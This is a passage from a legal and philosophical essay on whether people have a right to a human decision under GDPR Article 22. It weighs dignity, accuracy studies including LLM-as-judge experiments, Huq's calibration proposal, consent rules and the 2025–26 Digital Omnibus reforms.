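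This works reasonably well for contracts and consent, where Article 22 guarantees human intervention on request. For decisions that a statute authorises, it leaves the safeguards to the legislator, although a recital recommends human intervention in every case. If all of these decisions violated an inviolable right, no statute could permit them. It seems more likely that solely automated decisions offend dignity only sometimes, as Bygrave thought. Celeste and De Gregorio also write that Article 22 protects the dignity of humanity as a whole, and it is hard to see how one borrower's consent could waive that protection.

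The rule's French origin doesn't fit this reading very well either. If the German idea of dignity had produced the rule, it would probably have appeared first in German law. The closest thing to a dignity argument in the French debate was Senator Thyraud's wish to keep decisions humane. Later legislators linked the rule to dignity more openly, and the preamble of Convention 108+ refers to human dignity.

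### Why American law took another path

The United States has no general right like the one in Article 22, which may seem odd if dignity belongs to everyone. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Meg Leta Jones (2017) attributes the difference to the political and cultural history of data protection in Europe and the United States. In her account, European law came to treat human involvement as protecting the data subject's dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers were associated with fairness and objectivity.

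American credit law reflects some of that confidence. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes lenders give reasons when they refuse a loan, but a refused applicant has no right to a human decision. The act's rules also let a lender with a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age as a predictor, as long as the system doesn't count old age against her. A lender that relies on its employees' judgement has less freedom to consider age.

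This preference is easy to understand in a country where loan officers had refused people because of their race or sex. An applicant who expected prejudice could see a formula that ignored both as an improvement in how the bank treated her. The transatlantic difference may therefore come less from how much each side values dignity than from what each fears, with Americans worried about contemptuous loan officers and Europeans about machines that decide without considering the person.

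European governments didn't insist on their view abroad. Bygrave points out that the principle behind Article 15 was missing from the "safe harbor" agreement of 2000, which set conditions for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. He regretted this because he wanted data protection laws everywhere to include the principle. If the EU had regarded every solely automated judgement as a violation of human dignity, it would have been strange to leave the principle out. But the agreement was also a trade compromise, so the omission is only weak evidence of what Europeans believed.

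### Whether people feel demeaned

Some people find automated judgements degrading. Binns and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about fictional decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. In each case, software had decided against the person concerned. One participant said sarcastically that being refused a promotion by software really makes an employee feel valued. Others disliked having no chance to negotiate, and one called the system rude.

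A participant who objected to statistical prediction made the best-known remark, that the system was "reducing a human being to a percentage". The system had given an employee a 20% chance of success, and the participant thought it had not considered his actual ability. A human manager who relied on the same percentage would be open to the same objection. Another participant described an applicant as the victim of a system that had to generalise from somebody else's behaviour. These reactions support assessing people individually at least as much as they support having a human decide.

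Other participants weren't offended. One accepted the refusal of a loan because the explanation stated how much more income the applicant needed. Another found it hard to call a computer fair or unfair, since it only does what people tell it to. A third suggested that the fairest method might be to decide at random, which wouldn't involve recognizing anybody.

Binns and colleagues followed the interviews with online studies of 325 and 65 people, which measured fairness and understanding but included no question about respectful treatment. In early tests, people had struggled to apply some of the standard questions about respect to a computer. In the smaller study, participants who compared several kinds of explanation tended to rate a decision as less fair when the system justified it by describing a similar past customer, such as another driver who later had an accident. They generally preferred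 to hear which changes in the person's own circumstances would have led to a different result. In the larger study, where each participant saw only one kind of explanation, the kind made little difference.

The studies used imaginary decisions and had no human decision-maker for comparison, so they can't show that people would have felt better about a refusal from a person.

More recent experiments did compare humans with machines, but they mainly measured perceived fairness, which isn't the same as respect. Someone can think a procedure fair and still find it humiliating, as many people do with airport searches. Still, the results fit poorly with the dignity argument. Participants in the robot-court experiments cared more about accuracy than about whether the judge understood the party. Those in the 2026 study by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues were mostly satisfied with minimal human review,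 which gives a defendant hardly any of the recognition that the argument requires.

Even a perfect survey of people's feelings couldn't settle the moral question. Suppose software refuses a loan applicant, and the lender sends her a warm letter with an employee's signature. She feels respected because she believes somebody considered her case. If the dignity argument is right, the lender has still wronged her, and has also deceived her. A dishonest borrower, on the other hand, may feel insulted when a considerate loan officer refuses him, even though the officer treated him with respect.

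People also get used to dealing with machines. Customers once expected a bank clerk to hand them their money, and few now feel slighted by a cash dispenser. If people who grow up with automated decisions don't mind them, that might show either that the older generation was merely attached to a custom or that the younger one has learned to expect too little. We can't tell which from their feelings, because the disagreement is about what people should be able to expect.

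Feelings matter more if the wrong lies in what an organisation expresses by choosing to automate a decision. Whether a gesture is an insult depends partly on how people understand it, so if nobody took an automated refusal as a sign of contempt, it would be hard to call it one. Bygrave's legal test likewise takes account of what other people would find reasonable. The claim that only a person can give recognition doesn't depend on common opinion in this way. It implies that the applicant lacks something others owe her even if nobody, including her, misses it.

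## Whether a more accurate machine removes the objection

A refused loan applicant may care less about recognition than about whether the refusal was right. If she would have repaid the loan, she goes without money she needed, and the harm is the same whether software or a loan officer refused her. So if machines make fewer mistakes, a law that requires human decisions harms some applicants for the sake of principles they may not share.

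If 1,000 applicants would all repay, loan officers might wrongly refuse 100 of them, and software might wrongly refuse 60, including 30 whom the officers would have accepted. If the lender switched to software, 70 people whom the officers would have refused would get loans, and those 30 would lose theirs. Each of the 30 could truthfully say that a human would have lent to her, but if the lender kept its officers, 70 people could truthfully say that the software would have lent to them.

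Human decisions also depend on who happens to make them. The American legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of federal sentencing. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. According to one study he cites, differences between judges then doubled, and a defendant could get an extra six months just by drawing a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. The old sentences weren't necessarily better, since guidelines can be consistently too harsh, but it's hard to defend keeping someone in prison six months longer because of which judge was assigned the case.

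Requiring people to make decisions can lead to worse results, even where nobody's dignity is at stake. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. When people took over choosing the pipes, a far smaller share of their choices turned out to be defective.

### Formulas against human judgement

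Psychologists call a prediction "clinical" if a person weighs the evidence in her head and "mechanical" if a formula combines it. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two on questions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By one count, they did clearly better in 63 studies, clearly worse in eight, and about the same in the other 65.

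People did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This counts against the hope that a loan officer who meets the applicant will notice what the file leaves out. She may notice it, but she may also give too much weight to a firm handshake.

In the best-known later study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York bail cases, in which a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They measured crime mainly by missed court dates, and estimated that the algorithm could cut it by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%.

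These estimates are hard to check because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. The algorithm might rate him as safe because his record is clean, while the judge jailed him because he had said in court that he would run. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, they will credit the algorithm with a success it wouldn't have had.

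Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing judges who received similar mixes of cases but differed in leniency. For example, if a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800, the algorithm can pick 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 800 behaved because the lenient judge released them, so they can compare that group with the strict judge's 800. If fewer of the algorithm's 800 missed court, it chose better than the strict judge.

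This method can test the algorithm's choices to jail people, but not its choices to free people whom even lenient judges jailed. The headline figures therefore rely partly on guesses about jailed defendants. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refused, although it could lend to a few of them at random and see whether they repay.

The judges may also have been weighing more than the risk the algorithm predicted. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he has small children at home may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that the children mattered more. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. The point is weaker for loans, where the lender mostly wants to know whether it will be repaid.

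### Language models and judges

The older studies compared people with formulas that could only predict. A language model can also read a case file, apply a legal rule and write reasons. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the model GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army that commits crimes is guilty only if he directed his help specifically at those crimes.

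The original experiment varied whether an earlier ruling favoured the conviction and whether the defendant was a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier ruling regardless of the defendant, much as law students had done. When the ruling supported convicting the remorseful defendant, the model upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons.

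Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a more ordinary case. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash had $750,000 in losses for pain and similar harm, and the judge had to choose between Nebraska law, which would give her all of it, and Kansas law, which capped such awards at $250,000. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each chose the legally correct law in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who decided the same case chose it 52% of the time.

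The judges did about as well as tossing a coin, but the comparison probably overstates the machines' advantage. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. Half of the cases also depended on a flexible standard, the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allowed only one answer. The judges applied the damages cap in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, which suggests that some of them thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a disfigured woman. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. Whether the judges were inaccurate therefore depends partly on whether a judge should ever bend a rule to avoid injustice.

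Models have improved quickly at this kind of task. GPT-4.1 followed the law in only half of its runs in the same experiment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), it answered up to 88.4% of questions correctly on the knowledge test for Poland's public procurement appeal board, but scored just 37 points out of 100 for a written ruling. Low scores like that are a poor basis for an argument for human decisions, because newer models may already do better.

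The way models combine rules with fairness may be a more lasting difference from people. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They were also far more consistent than people, which helps anyone who fears a harsh judge but means that a mistake would affect everyone in the same situation.

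Consistency is also easy to confuse with accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared three models with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. All the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study infers that models that pass this test are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

A model can be closer than individual judges to the average sentence but further from the right one. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years in the same case. The average is 8 years, and the judges miss it by 2.4 years on average, while a model that always gives 9 years misses it by only one. But if the right sentence was 4 years, the model is wrong by five years and the judges by four on average. Being closer to what judges typically do has some value, but judges can err in the same direction.

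Accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *LLMS on TRIAL* (Hu et al., 2026) found that models acting as judges showed marked demographic biases, and that more accurate predictions were associated with more bias. One possible reason is that real courts are biased, so a model that predicts their decisions well also reproduces their prejudices.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

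Huq accepts that many government algorithms are badly flawed, but he doesn't think the remedy is a general right to a human decision. He considers whether such a right could be justified by overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the kind of reasoning the state owes people, or the wider effects on society, and finds none of these sufficient. Where a person and a machine can do the same task, he thinks the machine will often make fewer mistakes, and that human officials also often fail to let people take part or give them reasons.

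His hardest case comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. This seems to be exactly the kind of case people want a human to decide.

Huq answers that people who don't deserve to win an appeal to a human can also bring one. Besides the Catherine Taylors, whom the machine wrongly refused, there are applicants he calls Elizabeth Taylors, whom it refused correctly but who can tell a persuasive story. The official has no easy way to tell them apart. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but accurate grades and talk a fallible reviewer into raising them. Allowing appeals could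 therefore increase the number of errors and benefit people who are good at complaining.

He therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Taylor could complain that a defective system had classified her, but not merely that it got her case wrong. The remedy would be to test the system as a whole and repair it for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

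Huq is right that an audit can help thousands of people who would never appeal, but his answer to Taylor is too severe. Even if the background check meets industry standards and confuses only one applicant in 10,000 with somebody else, Taylor may be that applicant, and the official can correct her file in minutes. The Elizabeth Taylors are a reason to ask for evidence on appeal, but not to ignore an applicant who can prove that the debt or the criminal record belongs to a stranger.

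Calibration is also an incomplete test. A score is calibrated if predicted risks match actual rates, so that half of the people with a predicted default risk of 50% do default. Suppose software accepts applicants in a band with a 10% risk and refuses those in a band with a 50% risk, and both figures are exactly right for each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 10% risk | 80 | 40 |
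| Refused, 50% risk | 20 | 60 |
| Reliable borrowers in total | 82 | 66 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 10 | 30 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 12% | 45% |

A reliable borrower in group B is almost four times as likely to be turned away as one in the other group, although every score means the same thing in both groups. The lender could change the cut-off for one group, but it would then treat people with equal risk differently. Huq regards this conflict as a question of fairness, separate from whether a person or a machine decides, because loan officers would face it too. That seems right, but it means that applicants are owed more than good statistical calibration.

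The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and scholars, took a position close to Huq's in its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022). One principle is that a decision should not be denied legal effect solely because it is automated. Electronic commerce laws have a similar rule, under which a contract isn't void just because the parties made it by email. The institute doesn't treat automation as harmless, though, since another principle calls for human review of certain significant decisions.

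The principle that a decision isn't invalid merely because a machine made it protects people whom the machine has favoured. If a loan were void because no human had approved it, a borrower could lose her house when the lender found a better use for its money. The principle also requires a critic to point to some defect besides automation, such as wrong data or the lack of a hearing. Someone who relies on dignity will struggle to do that, because their objection is to the lack of a human judge. But a legally valid decision can still wrong someone, so the principle doesn't settle the moral dispute.

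Huq limited his argument to decisions by the state, and to tasks where plenty of past data allows good predictions. He thought machines couldn't make decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future. Language models now apply open-ended legal standards, though perhaps not well enough. If the only limits on machine decisions are technical, they will loosen as the technology improves, and in time his argument could extend to the criminal courts. Anyone who wants people to keep deciding criminal cases permanently needs a reason that would still apply if the machines were better.

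### Judges who could be judged in turn

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an objection that doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. They expect the argument that humans catch disastrous errors to weaken as machines improve, and they base their own on democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, the people who make decisions should be subject to the effects of such decisions themselves, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be accused of theft, but a machine couldn't. They therefore suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

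This test is different from the demand for recognition. A king who is immune from the law could understand a defendant completely and still fail it, because he risks nothing under the rules he applies, while a juror who is bound by those rules could pass with very little understanding.

Juries best fit the idea that people who apply a law should also be subject to it, because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants. Professional judges fit it less well. A judge with a secure salary is formally subject to eviction law but is very unlikely to lose her home under it. Human judges easily meet the requirement if formal exposure is enough, but many fail it if there must be a real prospect of the law being applied to them.

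Reversible roles, in which those who judge can also be judged, may matter because they make judges careful and keep laws tolerable. If so, a legislature could perhaps get the same benefits from machines, as long as its members were also subject to the machines' judgements. But legislators set rules for everyone in advance, while a jury decides what happens to one particular person. If equality requires a fellow citizen to make that decision, carefully written rules cannot replace it.

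Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect the idea with mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that people who could be in the defendant's place can show mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which nobody can automate even in principle. Huq is unimpressed by appeals to mercy because mercy is discretionary and nobody has a right to it. A defendant could reply that she claims a right only to a judge who is capable of mercy.

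The war-crimes experiment shows the danger of leaving room for mercy. Judges were more lenient towards the man who regretted the war, and that may have been mercy. But he was also a Croat and the other man was a Serb, so the experiment can't separate the effect of remorse from that of nationality. A system that allows mercy also allows favouritism, and the judges' written reasons would not reveal which it was.

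The role-reversal argument doesn't carry over easily to banks. A loan officer may well need a mortgage one day, and another lender's officer may refuse her, so in that sense the roles can change. But she mostly applies her employer's policy, and the lender itself never asks the applicant for a loan. More importantly, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is about citizens who govern each other. A court can imprison someone in the name of a public she belongs to, but a bank claims no such authority when it declines to do business with an applicant.

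The gap is narrower when a private decision works like a public one. If every lender, landlord and phone company relies on the same credit agency, its rating affects a person wherever they apply, much as a criminal record does. Even then, equality seems to require democratic control over the agency's methods more than it requires an employee to read each file. Welfare offices are more like courts, because they act for the public and any citizen might need them.

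### The loan refusal with one thing changed

In the original case, software scores the applicant at 540 and rejects her application. Its data may be wrong, the lender gives no reasons, and nothing she says can change the result. Each version below changes only one of these facts or adds a human signature.

If the machine made no errors, it would refuse only people who really would default, so this applicant would have defaulted. She couldn't complain that a hearing would have produced a better result, but if people are owed a say for its own sake, she still didn't get one. A manager who trusted the score wouldn't be trusting it too much, although somebody would still have had to choose what counts as a default. Her data shadow couldn't mislead the lender about the loan, because the forecast would already allow for any change in her habits. Using it would wrong her only if others treated it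 as a verdict on her character.

A more accurate machine doesn't answer the complaint about dignity, because still no human has considered the person affected. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a related argument about courts in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would rule would still rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, the right result isn't enough if the system didn't reach it for legal reasons. This matters much more for a court, which has to justify its rulings, than for a lender that only wants a forecast.

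If the machine explains its decision, the applicant knows what to dispute but still has nobody to dispute it with, so the explanation reduces the loss of participation without removing it. A fluent explanation of a bad decision could also worsen people's excessive trust in the machine. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of human rights cases and explained their predictions. Human graders' ratings of how comprehensive the explanations were had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the predictions were right.

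The explanation may also be false. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons models give actually drive their decisions. The same problem applies to the judges who never mentioned sympathy. Even a true explanation tells the applicant only about her data shadow, and it doesn't come from a person.

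**The applicant can argue with the machine and change its answer.** If a good argument reliably changes the result, she has most of the influence that the European Commission wanted for her in 1990, and the stored record no longer settles the decision. But the new score may look as objective as the old one, and the lender may trust it as blindly. The argument from dignity also still applies, since on that view she has been talking to something that can't recognise her as a person.

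If an employee approves the refusal without reading the file, the applicant is no better off. The employee's trust in the score is another instance of what worried the Commission in 1992, and the signature wrongly implies that someone considered the case. It may also make a faulty system look acceptable, as Green warned about human oversight in government.

| Change to the original case | Lost participation | False appearance of objectivity | Data shadow | Human dignity |
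|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine makes no errors | Partly survives | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Survives |
| The machine explains itself | Survives, but weaker | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The machine hears her and can change its answer | Mostly gone | Survives | Mostly gone | Survives |
| A human merely signs | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A lender could make the first three changes together, using software that is always right, explains its decisions and takes the applicant's reply into account. Almost the only objection left would be about dignity, which is a weak objection to an ordinary loan decision. But if the same software sentenced her for fraud, it would condemn her on behalf of her fellow citizens, none of whom had considered her case, and its accuracy would not remove that objection.

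## Which legal rule each reason supports

A legislator may think a lender wrongs a loan applicant by letting software alone refuse her. The legislator then has four main options: ban such decisions, let applicants object to them, allow them only if the applicant has consented or a contract requires them, or allow them but give the applicant a human review afterwards. These rules guard against different wrongs, so the choice depends on which reasons for the restriction the legislator accepts.

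Article 22 combines several of these designs. It restricts solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, statutes and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

### The four designs

A ban on solely automated decisions makes most sense as a protection of dignity. If a loan officer has to decide, somebody can at least recognise the applicant as a person. But the ban doesn't require the officer to speak to the applicant, and he will probably work from the same file as the software. The ban may even increase deference to the software, because a lender that would otherwise have employed nobody to decide now employs someone who sees the score. The French ban for courts avoids this problem because it forbids judges to rely on a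 profile even partly, so they have no reason to look at one. Someone worried mainly about deference should therefore care more about keeping the score from the human than about having a human decide.

A right to object lets software decide until the person asks for a human. It suits people who disagree about what is degrading, because the applicant can insist on a loan officer while the disability claimant keeps her online form. However, it lets them choose the procedure without giving them any influence over what happens in it. It also helps only people who know about the decision and act in time. Most people in Australia's robodebt pilots didn't respond to a letter about their income, and a notice about how a lender makes decisions would probably prompt even fewer to act.

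Under a consent rule, silence counts as a refusal. If 1,000 people apply for loans and only 50 would bother to object or to consent, software may decide 950 cases under a right to object but only 50 under a consent rule. In practice, the lender will make consent a condition of applying, and almost everyone will agree. Consent also doesn't change the score, the file or the managers' trust in them.

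Human review after the decision mainly serves participation and the correction of the data shadow. Once a loan applicant knows the result and the reasons for it, she can show that a debt on her record is someone else's. But the reviewer starts from the machine's refusal and is likely to defer to it unless the lender initially hides the score. The review may also come too late for an applicant who needed the money immediately.

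| | Participation | Deference | Data shadow | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | No hearing guaranteed | May make it worse | Same file | Served if a human really considers the case |
| **Right to object** | Choice of procedure | Little protection | Little correction | Served for those who object |
| **Consent or contract** | Choice of procedure, if it is free | No protection | No correction | Served only if people can waive it |
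| **Later human review** | Served if the reviewer listens | Little protection unless the reviewer can't see the score | Corrected for those who complain | Served for those who ask |

None of these designs stops a lender from sharing its decision with landlords and employers. That part of the worry about data shadows supports limits on sharing scores, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

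### The consent dispute of 1992

In 1992 the European Parliament proposed to let machines decide alone if the person consented, or if the two sides had a contract or something close to one. The European Commission refused, arguing that when the two sides are not on equal terms, "neither consent nor the hope of a contract provide a sufficient safeguard". It gave the example of a job-seeker.

Suppose an employer asks a job-seeker to tick a box agreeing that a computerised personality test will decide his application. If he doesn't tick it, someone else gets the job. His tick shows that he wants the job, but not that he finds the procedure acceptable. This reply to Parliament repeats the Commission's 1990 concern about powerful institutions.

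The European Commission's reason only partly supports its conclusion. It explains why consent fails between unequal parties, but the Commission rejected consent for everyone, including a customer who could easily go to another insurer that employs human underwriters. The same proposal required consent to be "freely given", which the Commission explained by citing the pressure an employer can put on a wage-earner. So a job-seeker who agreed under pressure would not have given valid consent anyway. The Commission may have doubted that anyone would check whether consent was freely given in thousands of hiring decisions, but it did not say so.

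It had reason to be suspicious of consent. Another article in the draft dealt with employers who make people use their right of access to obtain their files and hand them over. The right exists for the job-seeker's benefit, but an employer can make using it a condition of getting the job, and could abuse consent in the same way.

The contract exception is harder to reconcile with the Commission's reply. The exception allowed a machine to decide while the parties were concluding a contract, provided that the controller granted the person's request or otherwise protected her interests. A job-seeker is also hoping to conclude a contract. The Commission seems to have thought that agreement isn't enough by itself but that a contract with safeguards is. By the same reasoning, it could have accepted consent with safeguards.

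The GDPR, adopted in 2016, allows solely automated decisions when a person explicitly consents, but that person can still demand human intervention. One of its recitals also discourages relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, so a job-seeker's consent would probably still be invalid. The GDPR therefore keeps much of the Commission's concern about unequal power but drops the conclusion that consent should never count.

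### Whether people can waive their dignity

Neither side in this dispute mentioned dignity. If the Commission had thought that being judged by a machine was degrading in itself, it would not have mattered whether the two sides were equal. Some courts treat dignity as something a person cannot give up. In 1995 the Conseil d'État upheld a mayor's ban on a show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, although he had agreed to it and earned his living from it. If solely automated decisions violated dignity in the same way, the GDPR's consent exception would be a mistake.

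The exception is easier to defend if the recognition that dignity requires is owed to a particular person. People can usually waive what others owe them. A creditor can forgive a debt, and a widow can ask her husband's colleagues not to send condolences. A loan applicant could likewise tell the lender that she doesn't need a person to consider her case.

She should be able to change her mind, though, because people often agree to a procedure while expecting it to go well. Under Article 22, she can consent to a machine's decision, learn that it went against her, and then ask for a human. So she gives up human judgement only provisionally, which is much less troubling than giving it up for good.

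The argument from recognition works less well in criminal cases. If punishment requires the judgement of fellow citizens, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue, the defendant's consent may not be enough to let a machine decide, because other citizens also have an interest in who judges. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers data used by the police and criminal courts, is consistent with this, since its rule on automated decisions has no exception for consent. But the rule does let legislation authorise such decisions, so it doesn't make human judgement an absolute requirement.

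The consent exception therefore fits Bygrave's view that solely automated decisions offend dignity only in certain circumstances. It suggests that one is when an organisation imposes a machine's decision on someone who hasn't agreed to it.

### Approval by machine and refusal by a person

The European Commission explained its contract exception with a lending example. A lender could let software approve loans without human involvement. If the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant's interests, for instance by postponing its final answer until a person had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

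Having loan officers study only the applications that the software scores negatively saves a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software approves 700, and an officer needs 20 minutes to study an application properly. The officers then spend 100 hours on the remaining 300, compared with about 333 hours if they studied all 1,000. Nobody is refused a loan without a person considering the application, and most applicants get their money at once.

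But the arrangement does little to stop the loan officer from deferring to the software. Even if the lender hides the scores, she knows the software scored every file on her desk badly. The lender could fix this by mixing in some files the software had approved, so that she would have to judge each application for herself.

The example also leaves out Bygrave's objection that an approval can wrong someone. He describes a bank customer who got a loan but would have qualified for a better one, and an employee who had to take demeaning tests to get a job. Under the 1992 draft, the controller owed them no further safeguard because both had received what they asked for.

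A lender could exploit this by turning refusals into expensive approvals. In the earlier calculation, applicants who scored 540 had a 15% chance of default, and the lender earned €300 on each loan repaid and lost €2,700 on each default. Its expected result on such a loan was

0.85 × 300 − 0.15 × 2,700 = −€150,

so it refused them. If it charged enough to earn €480 on each loan repaid, and the higher price caused no extra defaults, the expected result would be

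0.85 × 480 − 0.15 × 2,700 = €3.

The lender can now approve everyone who scores 540 without a human having to review their applications. If the trainee doctor is among them, she gets her loan but pays €180 more than the applicants who scored 600. Whether this counts as granting her request depends on whether she asked simply for a loan or for one at a particular price.

The GDPR closes most of this gap. It has no exception for granted requests, so a borrower can ask for human intervention even if the software approved her loan, as long as the decision significantly affects her. She still has to find out that better terms were possible. Bygrave's objection is strongest in cases like this, where the software approves a loan on bad terms.

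### A right or a prohibition

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the rule forbids controllers to make certain decisions or merely lets people refuse them. The European Commission's 1992 memorandum supports both views. The Commission put the rule in a section on the right to object and wrote that a person "is not obliged to accept" such a decision. A few lines later, it described the strict application of a system's results as "prohibited".

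The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right rather than a prohibition, since people "have the right not to be subject to" the decisions it covers, and someone who has a right can choose not to use it. The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless legislation authorises them. The legislators may therefore have chosen not to write a prohibition into the GDPR.

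The structure of Article 22 suggests that people do not have to invoke the right for it to apply. If they did, anyone content with a machine's decision could do nothing, and the exception for explicit consent would have little purpose. The exception could still matter if consent stopped people from objecting later, but the GDPR lets those who have consented ask for human intervention anyway. A stronger argument is that people can demand human intervention even when an exception applies, so a main rule that only let them demand the same thing would give them hardly any more protection than the exceptions do.

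The national data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition in their 2018 guidelines, and the CJEU confirmed that reading in the SCHUFA case. Suppose a lender not covered by an exception lets software refuse 1,000 people, and 50 of them object. If Article 22 gave only a right to object, the lender could lawfully leave the other 950 refusals in place. Under the court's reading, all 1,000 refusals are unlawful, and the authority can act even if nobody complains.

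A prohibition fits the reasons that don't depend on what the individual wants. For example, managers who trust a score too much create a risk for every applicant, including those who have never heard of the score. A right to object fits better if the aim is to give people a choice, or recognition when they ask for it. But the prohibition isn't absolute, because the applicant can lift it by consenting. The court's ruling mainly determines who has to act first. The lender must find an exception before using software to decide, whereas under a right to object the applicant would have to protest.

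### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, gives the Commission's text with changes suggested by the Council's presidency.

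The Commission would remove the words about a right and state that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it meets one of the existing conditions on contracts, legislation or consent. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the current law as a general ban that the Commission wants to move away from. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also sees a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

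The new wording changes less than these criticisms suggest. "You may enter only with a ticket" keeps out the same people as "no entry without a ticket", so the wording by itself would not permit any additional decisions. It also fits the CJEU's reading quite well, because its limits on controllers apply even if nobody objects. The critics still have a point, since courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might be more generous to controllers if the article no longer began with a right.

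The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, an applicant can argue that automation isn't necessary for her loan contract because a loan officer could make the decision. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one. The lender would therefore have to compare its software with other software, but not with a loan officer.

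This change drops much of the argument from dignity. If people are owed human consideration, one of the best reasons not to use a machine is that a human could easily have decided. The change keeps more of the participation argument, because people who fall under the contract exception could still express their view and contest the result. The proposal does not address deference. It would also leave the job-seeker in a weaker position than in 1992, because an employer might rely on the prospect of a contract without asking for his consent, although the employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary.

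The package also affects people's ability to correct their data shadows. The Commission would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. The loan applicant would find the stranger's debt through an access request. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A driver who requests his file to get his account back is mainly trying to keep his income, and the company might argue that this isn't data protection.

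### The positions of the member states, Parliament and the authorities

The member states resisted parts of the proposal early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed a compromise text that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The June draft restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions and required a company that rejects an access request as abusive to demonstrate the abusive intention. But a recital listed an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse, and a company might use that example against a driver who is suing it.

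The June draft still accepted the Commission's main point about contracts. Under its recital, a controller is not barred from leaving a decision to a machine just because a human could also take it. The draft still worded the rule as a right, but it allowed the change that most weakens the case for human decisions. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Council of the EU note to the member states, has a long list of GDPR changes that leaves out Article 22, so the presidency apparently didn't consider this a major simplification. In the same note, the presidency argued that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles.

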